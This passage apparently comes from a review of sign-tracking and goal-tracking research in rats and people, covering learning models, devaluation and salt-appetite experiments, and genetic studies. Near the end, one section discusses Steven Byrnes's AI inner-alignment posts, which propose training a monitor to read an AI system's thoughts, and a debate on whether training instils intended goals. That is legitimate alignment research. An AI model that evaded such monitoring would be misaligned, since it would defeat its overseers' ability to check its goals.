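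The label "goal-tracker" is also looser here than in rats. The researchers acknowledge that they defined goal-tracking simply as the converse of sign-tracking, so they looked for separate signs of model-based learning. A goal-tracking rat has its head in the food cup, but the men in both groups spent most of the last second looking at the cue picture. The goal-trackers just looked at it slightly less when it signalled money.

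The evidence for model-based learning is also hard to separate from other effects of repetition. The five pairs never changed, so the state prediction error could only shrink, from 0.80 when a pair first appeared to about 0.07 on its sixteenth and last appearance. Anything else that fades with repetition, such as interest in the task, would follow a similar curve. The researchers note that they did not manipulate state learning. An experiment could do so by replacing a coin without warning with a different picture worth the same amount, which would produce a state prediction error but no reward prediction error.

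Some of the group differences also depended on which trials were analyzed. The difference in the accumbens was significant for wins and losses together but fell just short of significance for wins alone, and the reward signal did not appear for losses. When the researchers formed the groups from win trials only, the groups no longer differed consistently across the measures. The researchers suggest that halving the data left too little statistical power. That may be right, but the reliance on loss trials complicates the comparison with rats, whose lever never predicts anything bad.

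In their 2026 review of motivation and attention, Heck and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that human sign-tracking depends on dopamine. The rat recordings make a dopamine signal a likely source of the accumbens activity, but the experiment neither measured nor blocked dopamine.

The sample was also all male, and results from young men may not apply to women. *Toward a Translational Model of Sex‐Associated Pavlovian Phenotypes* (Degni and Garofalo, 2025) pooled gaze data from 232 people, 119 of them women, and found that men and women divided differently among the three groups, much as male and female rodents do.

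The team later repeated the comparison with 61 patients who had recently stopped drinking and 53 healthy people. According to Heck and colleagues' survey of human studies, sign-trackers and goal-trackers again differed in the kind of learning they used among the patients, but not among the healthy people. This is disappointing as a replication because the healthy group was more like the original sample.

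### The same rats on a choice task

Moin Afshar, Cinotti and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-mediated, model-free reinforcement-learning mechanisms in Pavlovian and instrumental tasks are related*, gave the same rats two tasks. Twenty hungry male rats had five days of lever training, then learned to make choices for sweetened condensed milk in a different chamber.

Each trial in the second task had two stages. The rat first pressed one of two levers, which lit up a pair of holes. It then poked its nose into one of those holes for a chance of milk. Some holes gave milk more often than others, and the better ones changed from time to time. For at least 35 days, each lever always lit the same pair of holes. In the next five sessions, which were the test, each lever lit its usual pair on 70 percent of trials and the other lever's pair on 30 percent.

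Those rare trials separate the two kinds of learning. Suppose a rat presses the left lever, unexpectedly gets the holes that usually go with the right lever, and finds milk. A model-free learner tends to press left again because that press was followed by milk, while a model-based learner tends to press right because the right lever is more likely to lead back to those holes. The researchers measured model-free learning by how much a reward made a rat repeat its last choice, and model-based learning by how much that effect depended on whether the lever had led to its usual holes.

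The rats used both kinds of learning. Nineteen remained in the analysis, after the researchers dropped one that pressed the same lever on 97 percent of trials. Their earlier behavior toward the lever predicted some of their later choices:

| Measure in the choice task | Related to sign-tracking? |
|---|---|
| Effect of reward on the next choice, with fixed lever–hole pairs | Yes |
| Effect of reward on the next choice, with rare switches (model-free) | Yes |
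| Dependence of that effect on the usual or rare holes (model-based) | No |
| Repeating a choice after a reward | Yes, more often in the half that sign-tracked more |
| Repeating a choice after no reward | No difference between the halves |

The rats made these choices at least five weeks after the lever training, in a different place and for a different food. They therefore differed in some lasting way that affected more than their behavior toward one lever. The effect was not large, and in the test sessions the two halves differed only just significantly in how often they repeated a rewarded choice.

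The lack of a link between sign-tracking and model-based learning is harder to interpret. If the Lesaint model's ω also governed the choice task, sign-trackers should have been both more model-free and less model-based. Moin Afshar and colleagues point out that only three of the 20 rats would have counted as goal-trackers, perhaps because hunger pushed the rats toward sign-tracking. With so few goal-trackers, the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

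But the results also fit a simpler idea, that some rats respond more strongly to rewards than others. Such a rat would quickly come to value the lever and would readily repeat whatever had just been rewarded, but its ability to plan might be the same as any other rat's. This would be a stable trait, though not the balance between two systems that the model describes. It would also explain why results on the two tasks were related, even though the choice task detects ordinary model-free learning, which does not produce sign-tracking in the Lesaint model.

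The researchers also estimated ω for each rat from its behavior in the lever task, with 1 again meaning model-based. Rats with a low ω were more model-free in the choice task but no different in their model-based learning. ω had a correlation of −0.89 with the sign-tracking score, but the two are nearly the same measure because both are calculated from the same lever presses and cup entries. Estimates of ω from the last two days alone correlated at only 0.41 with estimates from all five days, even though the five days include those two. A single rat's ω is evidently hard to estimate reliably from 125 trials.

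All the rats did the lever task first, and both tasks used levers, so the earlier training might have influenced the later choices. Moin Afshar and colleagues checked whether rats were more model-free with the lever in the familiar position, and found no difference. They accept that a more general influence is possible and that the second task should have used something other than levers.

### Children at a lever and drinkers at a screen

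Some researchers have built human versions of the rat experiment with real objects. Colaizzi, Flagel and colleagues (2023), in *The propensity to sign-track is associated with externalizing behavior*, gave 40 healthy children aged 9 to 12 one box with a lever and another that delivered tokens worth 20 cents. The lever appeared before each token, and the children did not have to touch it. Using Meyer and colleagues' index and a cut-off of 0.5, the researchers classed 19 children as sign-trackers. None was a goal-tracker (the lowest score was −0.18), so the comparison group was the other 21 children, who mostly divided their attention between the two boxes.

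Parents of the sign-trackers reported more problems with attention, defiance and getting along with others. The children did not differ in how impulsive they said they were or in their results on a behavioral test of impulsivity. Among the 29 children with usable brain scans, sign-tracking was associated with more activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional reactions, while the children waited for a possible reward.

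The two groups of children also differed in family circumstances. Household income was above $100,000 for 14 of the 21 children in the comparison group and 6 of the 19 sign-trackers. The parents of all 21 comparison children lived together, as did the parents of 13 sign-trackers. The researchers did not adjust for income or whether the parents lived together when they compared the parents' reports, so family circumstances could account for some of the difference in those reports.

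Studies of drinkers have produced mixed results. Ruhr University Bochum's *Higher alcohol consumption among people with a sign-tracking profile* (2026) describes a gaze experiment in which sign-trackers drank more. The same group then ran a nearly identical task with 159 young adults who drank at least occasionally. *Human sign-tracking and its relationship with attentional biases for alcohol* (Heck, Lesenfants and colleagues, September 2026) reports no clear relationship between sign-tracking and how much these participants drank.

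The new study also tested whether sign-trackers pay more attention to alcohol. Participants saw 60 pairs of pictures, each showing alcohol in one picture and something similar but unrelated to alcohol in the other. Sign-trackers looked at the alcohol first more often than intermediates did, but not reliably more often than goal-trackers did. The groups did not differ in how long they looked at the alcohol overall. Total looking time was modestly related to people's drinking (correlations of about 0.2), but first glances were not.

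### How well the human measures agree

The proportions of sign-trackers and goal-trackers also differed between the two drinking studies. The groups were fairly balanced in the earlier study, but in the later one 57 percent of people were goal-trackers and only 14 percent were sign-trackers. The earlier study offered a chance to win a 20-euro voucher, while the later one offered only virtual coins and badges, which may have made its cue less attractive. None of the children tested with the lever were goal-trackers. The share of sign-trackers in a human sample seems to depend at least as much on the task as on the people.

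Heck, Anselme and Quertemont (2026) gave 118 young adults either alcohol or a placebo, then showed them a cue that led to a reward either every time or half the time. People looked more at the cue when the reward was uncertain, just as rats respond more to a lever when its reward is uncertain. Alcohol made no reliable difference, although it increases sign-tracking in rats.

Many studies use a different kind of task. In one common task, people search a screen for a diamond among circles while the color of one circle shows how much they can earn on that trial. In some versions, looking at the colored circle cancels the reward, but people still look at it more when its color stands for a larger sum. The pigeons similarly kept pecking when pecking made them lose grain. Because the reward doesn't arrive at a particular place, the task can measure attraction to a cue but cannot identify a goal-tracker.

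The choice of task may affect conclusions about addiction. In a study of 49 people seeking treatment for alcohol problems, included in Heck and colleagues' survey, those more attracted to the colored circle were more likely to relapse within three months. But in the Berlin and Dresden team's study of patients, which used the gaze task with coins, goal-trackers were more likely to relapse. Links with impulsivity are also inconsistent. Of the four recent studies that used physical objects, two found sign-trackers more impulsive and two did not.

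Few studies take several measures from the same people. Wardle and colleagues did so with 90 adults, who learned that a picture came before their favorite snack. The researchers then measured attraction to the picture through ratings, approach, attention and bodily responses, and these measures did not correlate strongly. One laboratory might therefore call a person a sign-tracker when another would not.

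## What happens when the reward changes value or stops

Experimenters can test the two-system account by making the food unappealing after training. For example, a rat that has learned that a lever comes before sugar pellets might later eat the same pellets in its home cage and get sick. If the rat goes to the lever because of a value stored for the lever, the sickness should make no difference at first, because the lever was absent when the rat got sick. The rat should keep gnawing the lever until enough new trials have lowered that value. But if a rat goes to the cup because it expects a pellet there, it should lose interest the next time the lever appears.

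Psychologists call this procedure devaluation. They usually devalue a food by letting the animal eat it and then injecting lithium chloride, which causes nausea. A gentler method is to let the animal eat its fill just before the test. Either way, they run the test without food, because a rat that tasted the devalued pellets during the test could learn from them trial by trial, and both kinds of learning could then explain a change in its behavior.

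### Rats that kept going to the lever

The 48 rats in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* had learned that a lever came before liquid sucrose. Half of them then drank sucrose in their home cages and got an injection of lithium chloride right afterwards. The other half got the sucrose and the injection a day apart, so they had no reason to link the sucrose to the drug's effects. Two days later, many rats in the first group would not drink any sucrose.

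When the lever came back, the rats with the aversion pressed it more than they had in training. They also tended to visit the cup less, though that drop was not quite significant. Almost all of the change came from the rats that had favored the cup most. Among rats with the aversion, the training score accounted for 40 percent of the variation in how far a rat's score moved toward the lever. Goal-trackers' greater room to move in that direction does not seem to explain this, because goal-trackers in the control group had it too, and the training score accounted for almost none of the variation in that group.

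A stored value explains why the rats did not press less, but not why they pressed more. The extra presses probably came from rats that no longer had much reason to be at the cup. Lesaint and colleagues' model produces the same increase. In the worked example with a cup value of 0.2, the goal-tracker with an ω of 0.05 chooses the lever 34 percent of the time. If the food becomes worthless, the model-based system no longer prefers either place, so the choice depends only on the object values and the figure rises to 54 percent. For the sign-tracker with an ω of 0.5, it rises only from 76 to 83 percent.

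This sample leaned toward goal-tracking, and the researchers split it at the median score of −0.466, so many of their "sign-trackers" would count as intermediates in other studies. These rats also kept visiting the cup about as often as before, although they now disliked sucrose. The researchers suggest that the cup itself can become attractive to such rats, which would make some of their visits closer to sign-tracking than to goal-tracking.

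An experiment that measured only cup visits supports the same conclusion. In *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency*, Nasser, Chen and colleagues (2015) taught rats that a light on one wall came before two pellets in a cup on the opposite wall. Some of the rats then twice ate pellets in their home cages and fell ill. The researchers turned the light on again without food and measured how much time each rat spent with its head in the cup. They trained the rats with a lever only after this test, to find out which were sign-trackers.

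Among the 21 rats that turned out not to be sign-trackers, the aversion cut time in the cup early in the test from 51 percent to 26 percent. Among the 36 sign-trackers, it made no difference (43 percent without the aversion and 46 percent with it). The sign-trackers had learned the aversion just as well, since they ate an average of only 3 pellets when the researchers offered them 50 in the chamber after the test. Later tracking scores were only weakly related to how the rats with the aversion behaved, accounting for 15 percent of the variation.

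The two-system account treats going to the cup as model-based, yet future sign-trackers did not adjust this behavior. That suggests some rats are less flexible than others. In *The Nature of Phenotypic Variation in Pavlovian Conditioning*, Iliescu, Hall and colleagues (2018) found that flexibility depends on the behavior instead. They changed the relation between levers and food, for example by switching which of two levers came before the food. Both sign-trackers and goal-trackers adjusted their cup visits more readily than their lever contact. The two explanations could both be partly true if every rat has both kinds of learning and sign-trackers rely more on stored values, whether they approach the lever or the cup.

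Letting rats fill up on the reward before the test gives similar results. Patitucci, Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *The Origins of Individual Differences in How Learning Is Expressed in Rats*, trained rats with one lever that came before sucrose and another that did not, then let them drink sucrose before a test in which none was given. Goal-tracking fell but sign-tracking did not. Patitucci and colleagues point out that in earlier work every rat had filled up before the test, so any change could have come from a general loss of energy or appetite. *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like* reports the same difference between the two behaviors in adult rats.

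More training can make sign-trackers more sensitive to a drop in the reward's value. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, a full stomach had no effect on sign-trackers after limited training but reduced their approach to the lever after extended training. Illness still did not reduce it. Goal-trackers adjusted to a full stomach after both limited and extended training, at the lever as well as at the cup. The sign-trackers' results fit poorly with the idea that sign-tracking is a habit, because long practice usually makes an animal less sensitive to what its actions bring.

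### Rats that stopped

Other experimenters have found that spoiling the food does reduce sign-tracking. In 1982, Cleland and Davey trained rats with two levers and two rewards and repeatedly switched which lever went with which reward. When they spoiled a reward, the rats pressed less. In a preliminary 2014 report, Derman and Delamater described the same result with two levers and two distinguishable rewards in one session.

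Derman and colleagues published a fuller study in 2018 and concluded that sign-tracking is sensitive to devaluation after all. Cinotti and colleagues object that the study included no goal-trackers, so sign-trackers might be sensitive to devaluation but much less so than goal-trackers, as a mixture of two systems would predict. They also object to equating "model-free" with "insensitive to devaluation". A model-free learner does adjust to devalued food, but only after encountering the food again, and it adjusts slowly if many separate values have to change.

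Amaya and colleagues (2020) reported that sign-tracking fell when they devalued the food in the chamber where the rats had trained. Duffer, Gillis and Morrison (2023) used a similar method in *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects*. On alternate days, their rats ate pellets in the training chamber and then received lithium chloride. This continued until the rats refused every pellet, usually after four or five rounds. When the lever returned, both lever presses and cup visits were close to zero. In the 2015 study, which Morrison also led, lever pressing had risen.

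| Study | How the food lost its value | Did lever approach fall? | Did cup visits fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* | Illness once, in the home cage | No, it rose | Somewhat, in goal-trackers |
| Nasser and colleagues | Illness twice, in the home cage | Not measured | Yes, except in sign-trackers |
| Patitucci and colleagues | Full stomach | No | Yes |
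| *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* | Full stomach, or illness | In sign-trackers, only with a full stomach after extended training | Yes, in goal-trackers |
| Duffer and colleagues | Illness four or five times, in the training chamber | Yes, to almost nothing | Yes, to almost nothing |

Duffer and colleagues suggest that the place where the rats were made ill probably explains the difference. The number of illnesses also differs, but a weak aversion can't be the whole explanation. Nasser and colleagues' rats had been ill only twice, in their home cages, and still left nearly all the pellets they were offered in the chamber. Their strong dislike of the food had carried over to the chamber, but the sign-trackers did not act on it when the light came on.

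A rat that has repeatedly felt sick in the chamber may be reluctant to do anything there, regardless of what it knows about levers and pellets. Duffer and colleagues compared their rats with others that had not gone through the procedure at all, so they could not separate dislike of the pellets from dislike of the chamber. Dislike of the chamber does not as easily explain the results with two levers. If a rat avoids only the lever whose reward has been devalued, its reluctance must depend on knowing which lever goes with which reward. Perhaps rats keep track of that only when there is more than one reward.

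Neural responses to the lever also change quickly after devaluation. Duffer and colleagues found that accumbens neurons that normally fire at the lever responded much less within the first five trials. *Reward Bases* discusses an experiment in which the dopamine response to a lever was already smaller on the first trial after its reward lost value, before the animals had received that reward again. A dopamine signal that only reflected a stored value would not have changed by then.

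### When the food stops, or touching the cue cancels it

Experimenters can also stop delivering the food, a procedure called extinction. Studies by Ahrens and colleagues and by Beckmann and Chow, both from 2015, found that sign-tracking then lasts longer than goal-tracking. Gillis and Morrison found the same in seven of their rats, and the accumbens response to the cue also declined more slowly in the sign-trackers. Some of the neurons kept responding to the lever after the rats had stopped sign-tracking, which may help explain why the behavior can return later.

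The difference seems to reflect how the rats respond to levers more than any general stubbornness. Nasser and colleagues' control rats, which had no aversion, gave up visiting the cup at a similar rate whether or not they later became sign-trackers. In both groups, time in the cup had fallen to about 21 percent by the fifth to eighth trials.

Extinction is a weaker test of the two-system account than devaluation, because any learner has to discover that the food has stopped. How long a stored value lasts depends on the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, a lever's value falls from 1 to 0.12 after 20 trials without food. With the rate of 0.03 that Cinotti and colleagues used in their simulations, the value is still 0.47 after a full session of 25 trials and takes four sessions to fall to 0.05. The model therefore predicts slow extinction, but a planner that required more evidence before updating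 would also be slow.

Omission is more revealing because the animal still gets food if it leaves the cue alone. As described earlier, pigeons and chicks failed to do this. A planner that had learned the rule would stop pecking, but a bird acting on a stored value can keep pecking indefinitely. Suppose the bird pecks on a share of trials equal to the key's value. If the value is 0.8, it pecks on 80 percent of trials and gets grain on the other 20 percent, so the value falls. If the value is 0.2, it gets grain on 80 percent of trials, so the value rises. The value settles at 0.5, where the bird pecks on half the trials and loses half its grain.

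### From repulsion to attraction

In most devaluation experiments, a good reward turns bad. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge of the University of Michigan reported the reverse, a bad outcome turning good, in rats that had never been short of salt. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, a 2024 essay by Steven Byrnes, describes the procedure. A lever came out of the wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device squirted intensely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats soon avoided this lever, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled a different lever that came before sugar water.

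Robinson and Berridge then injected two drugs that together make a rat feel a severe lack of salt. The next time the salt lever appeared, no salt water followed it, so the rats had no chance to find out that salt now tasted good. They went straight to the lever, jumped on it and gnawed it.

The salt water went directly into the mouth, so there was no cup to wait at and no way to identify goal-trackers. But approaching and gnawing a lever that does nothing is sign-tracking, and the animals had switched from avoiding the lever to approaching it without any new trials.

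The result fits older findings. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, by Zhang and colleagues (2009), describes experiments in which rats drank a sour or bitter liquid mixed with salt. When the rats later lacked salt for the first time, they sought out the sour or bitter taste by itself, although they had never tasted salt in that condition.

### Why one stored number is not enough

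Suppose training has left the salt lever with a value of −0.8. The update rule changes this value only after a trial that goes better or worse than expected, and there has been no trial since the injections, so the value is still −0.8 when the lever appears and the rat should back away. If salt is now worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the value would take six trials with salt to rise above zero.

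The object values in Lesaint and colleagues' model have this problem, and the model-based half does not solve it. That half predicts that salt water will follow the lever, but its stored reward for salt water also comes from past experience and is therefore negative. Even if that reward were updated to positive, the model-based half would not favor going to the lever, because the salt water arrives wherever the rat is.

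An older idea is that the body's needs adjust a cue's pull at the moment the cue appears. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces it to Frederick Toates, who proposed in the 1980s that a food cue is more attractive to a hungry animal for much the same reason that food tastes better to one. Meyer and colleagues likewise describe sign-tracking as the product of a cue's learned value and the body's current drive. Zhang and colleagues built the idea into a model of prediction-error learning. In its simplest form, the cue's pull is

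$$W = \kappa V$$

where $V$ is the stored value and $\kappa$ is a positive number that depends on the animal's condition. For hunger this works well. A food lever with a value of 0.6 has a pull of 0.6 when κ is 1, a pull of 1.2 if hunger raises κ to 2, and a pull of only 0.06 if a large meal lowers κ to 0.1.

Multiplying by κ fails for the salt lever because a positive number times a negative number is always negative. If a need for salt raises κ to 2, the pull goes from −0.8 to −1.6, and the rat should find the lever twice as repulsive. Lowering κ brings the pull closer to zero but never makes it positive.

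Zhang and colleagues count salt cues among their model's successes. For these cues, the model has to add a number for the body's condition to the cue's value instead of multiplying the two. Adding 1.5 to −0.8 gives 0.7, which makes the cue attractive. But adding 1.5 to every cue's value would also make a lever that predicted an electric shock more attractive. The addition must apply only to salt cues, and a single number attached to the lever does not record whether the lever predicts salt, a shock or a loud noise.

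### Recording what kind of reward is coming

Peter Dayan and Berridge addressed this problem in 2014 by proposing that Pavlovian learning, like planning, can be model-based. On their account, the lever reminds the rat of the specific outcome it predicts, an intensely salty taste, and the brain values that taste according to the body's current needs. If the value is positive, the lever becomes attractive at once. But the rat does not choose the lever as a means to anything, and chewing on it brings no salt.

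A learner could get a similar result with much less knowledge. *Reward Bases* proposes that the brain keeps separate predictions for different types of reward and weights each by how much the animal currently needs it:

$$V(\text{cue}) = \sum_i m_i\,V_i(\text{cue})$$

Here $V_i$ is how much of reward type $i$ the cue predicts, learned from prediction errors, and $m_i$ is the current weight of that type. The model explains why a dopamine response can shrink on the first trial after devaluation, because the weight changes before the animal learns anything new about the lever. If a weight can be negative, the model also applies to the salt lever. The lever predicts one unit of salt, so when the body runs short of salt and the weight for salt rises from −0.8 to 0.8, the lever's value does too.

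It is hard to say whether such a learner is model-free. It learns from prediction errors and cannot work through a series of events step by step. But it records what kind of outcome each cue leads to, which an ordinary stored value does not.

Both accounts must explain how the brain can value salt correctly in a state it has never experienced. Evolution probably supplied this ability. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* treats salt appetite as a natural drive that makes salt attractive or aversive depending on the body's sodium level, even the first time an animal runs short. This still doesn't explain how an inborn response to the taste of salt affects a learned response to a lever.

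### Salt-starved rats and the goals of machines

Byrnes (2020) had first addressed that gap in a blog post, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, where he asked how the genome could give a rat a goal that applied to something as arbitrary as a lever. He studies how brains acquire motivations in the hope of controlling those of future AI systems. Inner alignment is the problem of making a trained agent pursue the goal its programmers intended. The rats interested him because they acted on a useful goal the first time they needed it, without any reward for doing so.

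His answer divides the brain into two parts. One part, mainly the neocortex, learns a model of the world from scratch and favors thoughts and actions likely to bring reward. The other, which he called the subcortex, gives the reward according to inborn rules. One such rule would reward the neocortex for expecting salt when the body lacks it. When the lever appears, the rat remembers the taste of salt, the subcortex rewards that thought, and the rat acts on it.

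For this to work, the subcortex must be able to detect when the neocortex is thinking of salt. Byrnes considered three ways it might do so and preferred a small learning system trained by the taste buds. Whenever the rat tastes salt, this system learns which patterns of neocortical activity came just before, so it can later recognize them when the rat only expects or imagines salt. Byrnes suggested that engineers might similarly train a monitor to recognize what an AI system is thinking about, and reward the system for the right thoughts.

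Commenters pointed out several weaknesses. One observed that if thinking about food were rewarding in itself, a hungry animal could just sit and fantasize. Byrnes changed the proposal so that the reward depends on changes in the rat's expectation of salt. The rat gains reward when it begins to expect salt and loses the same amount if it stops expecting it without getting any.

Adam Gleave, another commenter, doubted that the experiment was beyond ordinary reinforcement learning. A planner that had learned that the lever leads to salt water could look up what salt water is worth to a salt-starved rat and choose the lever. Byrnes replied that this works only if the planner can compute the true reward for situations it has never been in. The game-playing program AlphaZero can do that because it is given the rules of the game, which determine who has won. Its successor MuZero has to estimate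 rewards from those it has already received, so it could not predict that salt had become good. Gleave accepted the distinction. The disagreement was more about where an agent's knowledge of value comes from than about model-based learning. A rat's brain is unlikely to contain a reward function that it can apply to any imaginable situation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected to Byrnes's statement that the genome had successfully installed a goal. Natural selection favored whatever left more descendants, but it produced rats that have no concept of leaving descendants. They have complicated machinery that happens, among other things, to make salt attractive when the body needs it. Yudkowsky argued that this result is bizarre when judged by what selection favored, and that people find it natural because they have the same machinery.

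Byrnes answered that he and Yudkowsky were comparing the programmer to different things. If training an AI system resembles evolution, Yudkowsky's objection holds. Byrnes had in mind programmers who write the learning algorithm and its reward rules directly, so their role matches the genome's. Companies now train language models mostly by adjusting a network's weights until its outputs score well, and neither comparison fits that exactly. But Yudkowsky's point about the rats doesn't depend on which comparison is right. A need for salt is a goal that helped rats reproduce, and its success is little evidence about whether evolution could have given them reproduction itself as a goal.

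Byrnes has since marked *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* as out of date, with a note directing readers to the 2024 essay, which keeps the inborn response to expected salt but revises the account of how it leads to action. In a comment on the original post, he had already conceded that he had neglected the oddity of rats gnawing the lever when doing so is pointless. He suggested that when the brainstem expects something very good, it in effect prompts the rest of the brain to continue vigorously with whatever it is thinking about. On this account, the thought that comes just before a reward in normal life is usually about the action that brings it. In these experiments the reward arrives whatever the rat does, so the rat acts on whatever has its attention, becoming a sign-tracker if that is the lever and a goal-tracker if it is the cup.

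Byrnes offers no experiment to support this explanation of the split, and the explanation doesn't account for why a rat's attention goes to the same place each day. But it shows how rats could differ without having different learning systems.

### How far "model-free" fits

Rats do not always know what a reward is worth to them when their condition changes. The 2024 essay contrasts the salt experiment with one by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they favored the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty and so could discover how good it was.

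Byrnes thinks the delay is one likely reason. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out until the moment the salt arrived, but Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press, walk to another place and open a flap. Byrnes proposes that inborn responses anticipate only the next few seconds, while learned values work over much longer delays. Balleine had noticed something similar in an early study, where rats that had trained hungry and were now full still pressed the lever often but did not go on to open the flap to the food.

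Delay does not explain why sign-trackers ignore the food's loss of value, because in the usual experiment, too, the lever stays out until the food comes. A better explanation may be that a rat short of salt still needs it when it sees the lever, whereas a rat that was sick two days ago feels well by then and may not feel disgust until it meets the food. Dickinson described a similar experience. He ate watermelon on holiday in Sicily, was sick that evening from too much wine, and happily set off the next morning to buy more. He felt queasy only when he saw the melons.

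This could explain why extended training made sign-trackers responsive to a full stomach but not to illness. It does not explain why a full stomach had no effect after limited training, or in Patitucci and colleagues' rats. A severe lack of salt is also more urgent than having had enough sugar.

Byrnes raises a doubt about the salt result. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up, and their ordinary feed probably tasted a little salty, so they might have learned that salt is good when the body needs it. Something like this seems to happen with sugar water. Rats that have never drunk it while thirsty prefer it when thirsty if it is weak enough to taste like plain water. But even if the rats in the salt experiment had learned the value of salt, they had learned nothing good about the lever, and they still had to connect it with salt to find it attractive.

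Sign-tracking therefore can't be model-free in the strict sense of depending on one stored value and no knowledge of what the cue predicts. The term is still useful for the standard experiment, with one lever, one food and about a week of training, where sign-trackers mostly behave as if the lever had its own value, which doesn't change when the food is spoiled. It also correctly implies that the rat isn't gnawing the lever as part of a plan. The salt-starved rats changed what they wanted as soon as their needs changed, but they then chewed the lever even though they had never gotten anything by doing so.

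## Where the difference between animals comes from

Lesaint and colleagues fixed the weighting parameter in their model in advance, but in real rats something else must produce the difference. Two rats given the same lever and pellets can still differ in their genes, their early lives, how their brains respond to dopamine before training, and what happens to them in the first few trials.

Researchers have collected much more evidence about genes than about chance events during training, partly because genes are easier to study. This imbalance therefore doesn't show that genes matter more.

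### Rats bred for exploring

The clearest evidence that genes matter comes from the two bred lines of rats that Flagel and colleagues used in their dopamine experiments. Chitre, Hebda-Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Genome-wide association study in a rat model of temperament*, explain that the breeders selected rats for how much they explored an unfamiliar place, not for sign-tracking. Yet by the twentieth generation, Flagel and colleagues found that the high-exploring line reliably sign-tracked and the low-exploring line reliably goal-tracked. Genes are very likely the cause, although mothers from the two lines might also raise their pups differently.

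This result is surprising because activity in a new place does not predict sign-tracking in ordinary rats. Some genes may affect both traits, but too weakly for the link to show up without many generations of selection. The link could also have arisen by chance, because a breeding line descends from a limited number of animals, and gene variants unrelated to exploration can become common or disappear at random. If a variant that promotes sign-tracking became common this way in the high-exploring line, the two traits would then go together in that line. Breeding several independent lines in each direction would show which explanation is right.

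*Alcohol-Preferring Rats Show Goal Oriented Behaviour to Food Incentives* compares another pair of lines, one alcohol-preferring and one non-preferring. The alcohol-preferring rats pressed the lever less and went to the food cup more, although in ordinary populations sign-trackers tend to drink more alcohol. Breeding can evidently shift sign-tracking as a side effect, so a trait that accompanies sign-tracking in one pair of lines need not accompany it in rats generally.

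### The same name for different rats

Many laboratories buy Sprague Dawley rats, which all descend from a cross made in 1925. Suppliers avoid mating close relatives to keep the animals genetically varied. *Variation in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Behavior* (Fitzpatrick, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2013) compared 442 males from the supplier Harlan with 115 from Charles River, all trained in the usual way at the University of Michigan. By the last two days of training, the Harlan rats favored the lever on average, while the Charles River rats favored the cup.

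Colonies of the same supplier also differed. Two Charles River colonies were both in Portage, Michigan, so their rats made the same journey to the laboratory, but rats from one colony showed more goal-tracking than rats from the other.

Gileta, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic characterization of outbred Sprague Dawley rats*, confirmed the difference between suppliers in 4,061 males and examined their DNA. The two suppliers' rats were more than twice as far apart as major human lineages by a standard measure of genetic distance. Colonies from the same supplier were much closer. The proportion of sign-trackers in a study therefore probably depends on where the laboratory orders its rats, as well as on the cutoffs it uses to classify them.

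Mixing rats from different suppliers can also create misleading correlations. Suppose one supplier's rats sign-track more and are also more impulsive. A mixed sample will then show a link between the two traits, even if they are unrelated within each supplier's rats.

These findings don't prove that the suppliers' rats sign-track differently because of their genes. Each colony has its own rooms, staff and routines, and neither study could separate their effects from those of inheritance. Gileta and colleagues suggest breeding both kinds of rat in one facility and testing the offspring. Swapping newborn pups between mothers of the two kinds would also separate the effects of a pup's genes from those of the care it receives.

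### How much of the variation goes with genes

Researchers can estimate the influence of genes without breeding special lines. They measure hundreds of thousands or millions of small DNA differences among rats and test whether genetically more similar rats also behave more alike. This lets them estimate SNP heritability, the proportion of variation in a trait associated with the measured DNA differences.

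King, Chitre and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic Loci Influencing Cue-Reactivity in Heterogeneous Stock Rats*, did this with 1,596 male and female rats descended from a mixture of eight inbred strains. They used the rats' behavior on the fifth day of lever training and in the nose-poke test the next day.

| Measure | SNP heritability |
|---|---|
| Lever contacts in training | 21% |
| Time to reach the lever | 22% |
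| Food-cup entries while the lever was out | 11% |
| Overall tracking index | 15% |
| Lever presses in the nose-poke test | 22% |
| Ratio of useful to useless pokes | 5% |

Gileta and colleagues got similar figures for the Charles River rats (4 to 21 percent, depending on the measure) and lower ones for the Harlan rats (4 to 11 percent).

A heritability of 15 percent means that the genetic differences the method detects account for about 15 percent of the variation in sign-tracking within one population, not 15 percent of a particular rat's sign-tracking. The other 85 percent includes differences in rearing and other experience, but also the effects of DNA differences that the method misses, errors in measuring behavior, and chance. Accidents during training could therefore explain some of the variation, but a low heritability is not evidence that they do.

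Selective breeding can produce lines that differ reliably even when heritability is low. Suppose a trait has a heritability of 0.2, and in each generation the breeder mates animals that are one standard deviation above the average. The next generation's average will be about 0.2 standard deviations higher. If heritability stayed constant, 20 generations would raise the average by 4 standard deviations, beyond almost every animal in the original population. The breeders of the real lines selected for exploration, so the change was less direct, but small inherited effects can add up in the same way.

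The 5 percent at the bottom of the table is for the ratio of useful to useless pokes, the measure that depends least on handling the lever. A ratio of two poke counts is noisy, which would lower the estimate. Still, most of the evidence that genes affect how much rats want the lever shows only that genes affect how much rats handle it. King and colleagues found that almost the same genetic influences lay behind lever contacts in training and the Incentive Value Index, but that index also includes lever presses.

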